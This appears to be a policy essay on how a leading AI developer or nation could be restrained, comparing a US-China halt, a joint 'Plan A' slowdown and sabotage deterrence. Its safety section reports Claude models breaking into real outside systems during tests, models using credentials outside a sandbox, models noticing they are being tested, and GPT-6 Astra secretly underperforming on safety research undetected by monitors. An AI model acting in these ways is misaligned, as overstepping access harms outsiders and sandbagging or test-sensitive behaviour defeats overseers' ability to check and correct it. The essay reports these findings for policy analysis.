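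The second premise is less controversial. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists the spread of harm across borders among the main reasons to prefer international rules to national ones. For example, a cyberattack or an engineered disease that began in California would spread to other countries.

The value of a bargain depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and the laggard's has a 5 per cent chance. Together they create a risk of 14.5 per cent. If the laggard fully keeps a promise to abstain, the risk falls to 10 per cent, a reduction of less than a third. If the leader also uses the reduced competitive pressure to halve its own risk, the total falls to 5 per cent. But if the laggard's programme had a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its abstention alone would cut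 the total from 37 per cent to 10 per cent. The case for sharing without restraint is therefore strongest when the laggard is much more dangerous than the leader.

### Whether a lead makes the leader careful

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic would reply that a secure lead gives the leader time for safety work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone today, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. With a larger lead, the United States could pause for longer.

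The leader could also use the time to get further ahead. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario and set of recommendations from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own. It warns that a company that managed to keep control of superintelligence might use its lead to take power. A national lead may not give any company much time either, since American developers compete with one another as well as with China.

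In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies said publicly that they wanted to slow AI development. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning about the dangers of AI, and Amodei published a plan for slowing advanced development. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

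Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory have slowed their own work at any time. The companies' proposals instead depended on acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Competition, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump were all obstacles. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models on 9 November and went public ten days later.

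A company can release a model and still develop the next one more slowly, so this does not show that Anthropic broke its word. But the companies were already ahead of China and still did not think they could stop alone. Something else would have to make them use the lead for safety, such as fear of their own systems, a law at home, or pressure from other countries.

### How safe the strongest models are

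In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and kept going. Anthropic considered this reckless, though it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The incidents support the first two premises on a small scale, because the failures began at a leading developer and affected outsiders.

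Anthropic nevertheless judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that claim. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. That reason becomes weaker as models improve. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

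In November Anthropic tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). But the new model also said more often that it suspected a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1 per cent figure may be too low.

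OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent in matching tasks presented as work on making AI more capable. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts, and some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, were ones it might reasonably have refused openly. Still, such underperformance could reduce the value of a lead, because a leader that plans to use its extra time for safety research will probably rely on AI to do much of it.

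These findings mostly concern models that the companies have released or were about to release. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have much more powerful models that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Anthropic said keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. If so, rules that apply only when a company releases a model would take effect too late.

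The evidence shows that neither the developers nor outside reviewers can yet rule out serious misalignment in a more capable model. This makes the leader's own programme one of the main dangers, even without evidence that the leaders' systems are about to cause a catastrophe.

### A halt that includes the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and developers could carry out smaller ones freely.

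The ban is strict, with a threshold a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in Belfield's example. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute. Other treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews would regulate training above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, though several would allow larger runs under supervision or in a joint international laboratory. That paper's own proposal, also milder than the ban, would let developers train models above a threshold if they passed audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable.

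A limit on compute would stop working if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. They would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They regret having to ban research and would keep the ban as narrow as possible.

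To check compliance, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and put nearly all of them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips elsewhere. At the speed used earlier for Qatar's chips, 16 of them would take about 18 days to complete a training run of 10²² calculations and about five years for one of 10²⁴. The rule would prevent a large secret run, but not a small one. After two more years of research, however, the same 16 chips could match the model from the five-year run in under seven months, so the chip limit also depends on the research ban.

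At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices might show whether a chip was training a model or only running one. Research is harder to monitor, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars, and train medium-sized models using approved methods. This makes the agreement much easier to accept than a ban on AI. But Scher and colleagues assumed that governments would act before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous merely to run. They say that if such a model already existed, the coalition would also need more invasive controls on its use. The internal models that worry employees at Anthropic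 and OpenAI may already raise that problem.

Countries outside the agreement would get both offers and threats. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and chip-making tools, and members could refuse to import their AI services. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its largest groups of chips, and would face the same measures if it then tried to build superintelligence.

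MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good historical examples of how governments can treat countries that break such norms. The examples are not very reassuring, since North Korea kept its bombs and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes. Finding every copy of a model after an attack on a data centre could be even harder.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would end the American lead. It could also expose secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they might abuse. Scher and colleagues think a race would carry a greater risk of dictatorship, since a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and smaller commitments.

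### Plan A

AI Futures Project worries that a very long halt would collapse, and recommends a slower race under joint control. In its launch announcement, it describes a scenario in which a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, reports in its summary of the scenario that AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

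The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both can audit.
3. In the early 2030s companies resume training, under a limit on capability that rises at the same rate in both countries.
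4. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use it for safety research inside secure data centres.
5. They allow superintelligence only when they are confident that they can make it safe, which in the scenario is in 2040.

Audits would show each government what the other was doing, but Plan A goes further and makes the research itself public. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as close to letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Outsiders could then spot dangerous training methods, and governments could agree to ban them. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private.

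Under Plan A, dozens of companies in several countries could catch up with the frontier. The leader would therefore be sharing its training methods, which it could not take back, and O'Keefe would avoid sharing of that kind. Plan A reduces the danger by controlling the chips that a rival would need to use the methods. The leader would deliberately give up its advantage, so it would be sharing power as well as benefits.

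"Mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to stop either side from using the truce to prepare for a new race. Each country could, for example, control switches that could destroy the computing power its rival had built since the deal. If the agreement collapsed, neither would keep the computing power it had added. This would address the main weakness in Gan's model of a pause, where growing stocks of chips made cheating faster every year. But a false alarm or a hacker could set off the switches, and the damage would grow as the economy came to depend on AI.

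The plan assumes that the governments would find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a country with a million H100s, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in a little over six months. According to Alexander, AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. That estimate matters a great deal because the secret project could also use all the published research. It is also one reason the plan aims to finish within about ten years.

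China has clearer reasons to accept a proposal like this than to accept the entente. It is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and it may share the American fear of losing control. Similarly, the laggard in Stafford and Trager's example preferred a freeze to a deal in which only the leader continued. The leader has more to lose, so to accept, it would have to believe that its own success was dangerous or that it might not win.

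Other countries matter much less to the plan. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a "nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI alone. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no settled rule for deciding which training methods to ban, and that the answer depends on what most countries think, weighted by their bargaining power. Small countries would then learn about a danger through transparency without having much say over it, which is close to India's complaint about the IAEA in 1956.

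### Restraint through threats

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals can restrain a leading state even if it signs no agreement. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, others would sabotage the effort, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI powers.

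| | Halt | Plan A | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What restrains the leader | Ban on large training runs and some research | Agreed limit on capability, which rises over time | Fear of an attack on its project |
| How rivals know what it is doing | Inspectors and tracked chips | Audits and public research | Their own intelligence |
| What sharing is for | Persuading smaller countries to join | Letting rivals catch up; including other countries | The threat works without it |

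Threats of sabotage do not require the leader's consent, which may be hard to get. But they would be better at deterring a bid for dominance than at preventing ordinary carelessness. A rival might not notice that a company had skipped a safety test, and might be skipping the same test itself. Countries that cannot carry out sabotage would have no influence, even though an accident could harm them just as badly.

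The three ideas also overlap. Scher and colleagues would use sabotage as a last resort against a country that broke the rules, and Plan A makes both countries' new computers vulnerable by agreement. Under those two plans, unlike the third, a government would know in advance what it was forbidden to do. Benefit sharing could make such rules more attractive, but it would not exempt the leader from restraint under any of the three.

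### How far governments have gone

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

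The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even if both governments are sincere, the agreement would limit how they use AI in war but not what they train. Like Article VI of the NPT, the promises so far contain no numbers or deadlines. An incident channel could still be useful, because a government that has lost control of a system could warn the other government before it mistook the result for an attack.

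Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

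None of those four subjects is a limit on training or capability, though independent checks might lead to one if governments agreed on what to do when a model failed them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The compact is still a proposal, and no country has yet accepted a limit on its own frontier development.

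The leader could also restrain itself through its own laws, without waiting for China. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that it does not work for one country to slow down alone, but cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The US government already has some power to act. In June, it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

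Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, which Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Scher and colleagues or AI Futures Project want from the leader, because it could restrain development before release. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have started until the middle of 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects transformative AI.
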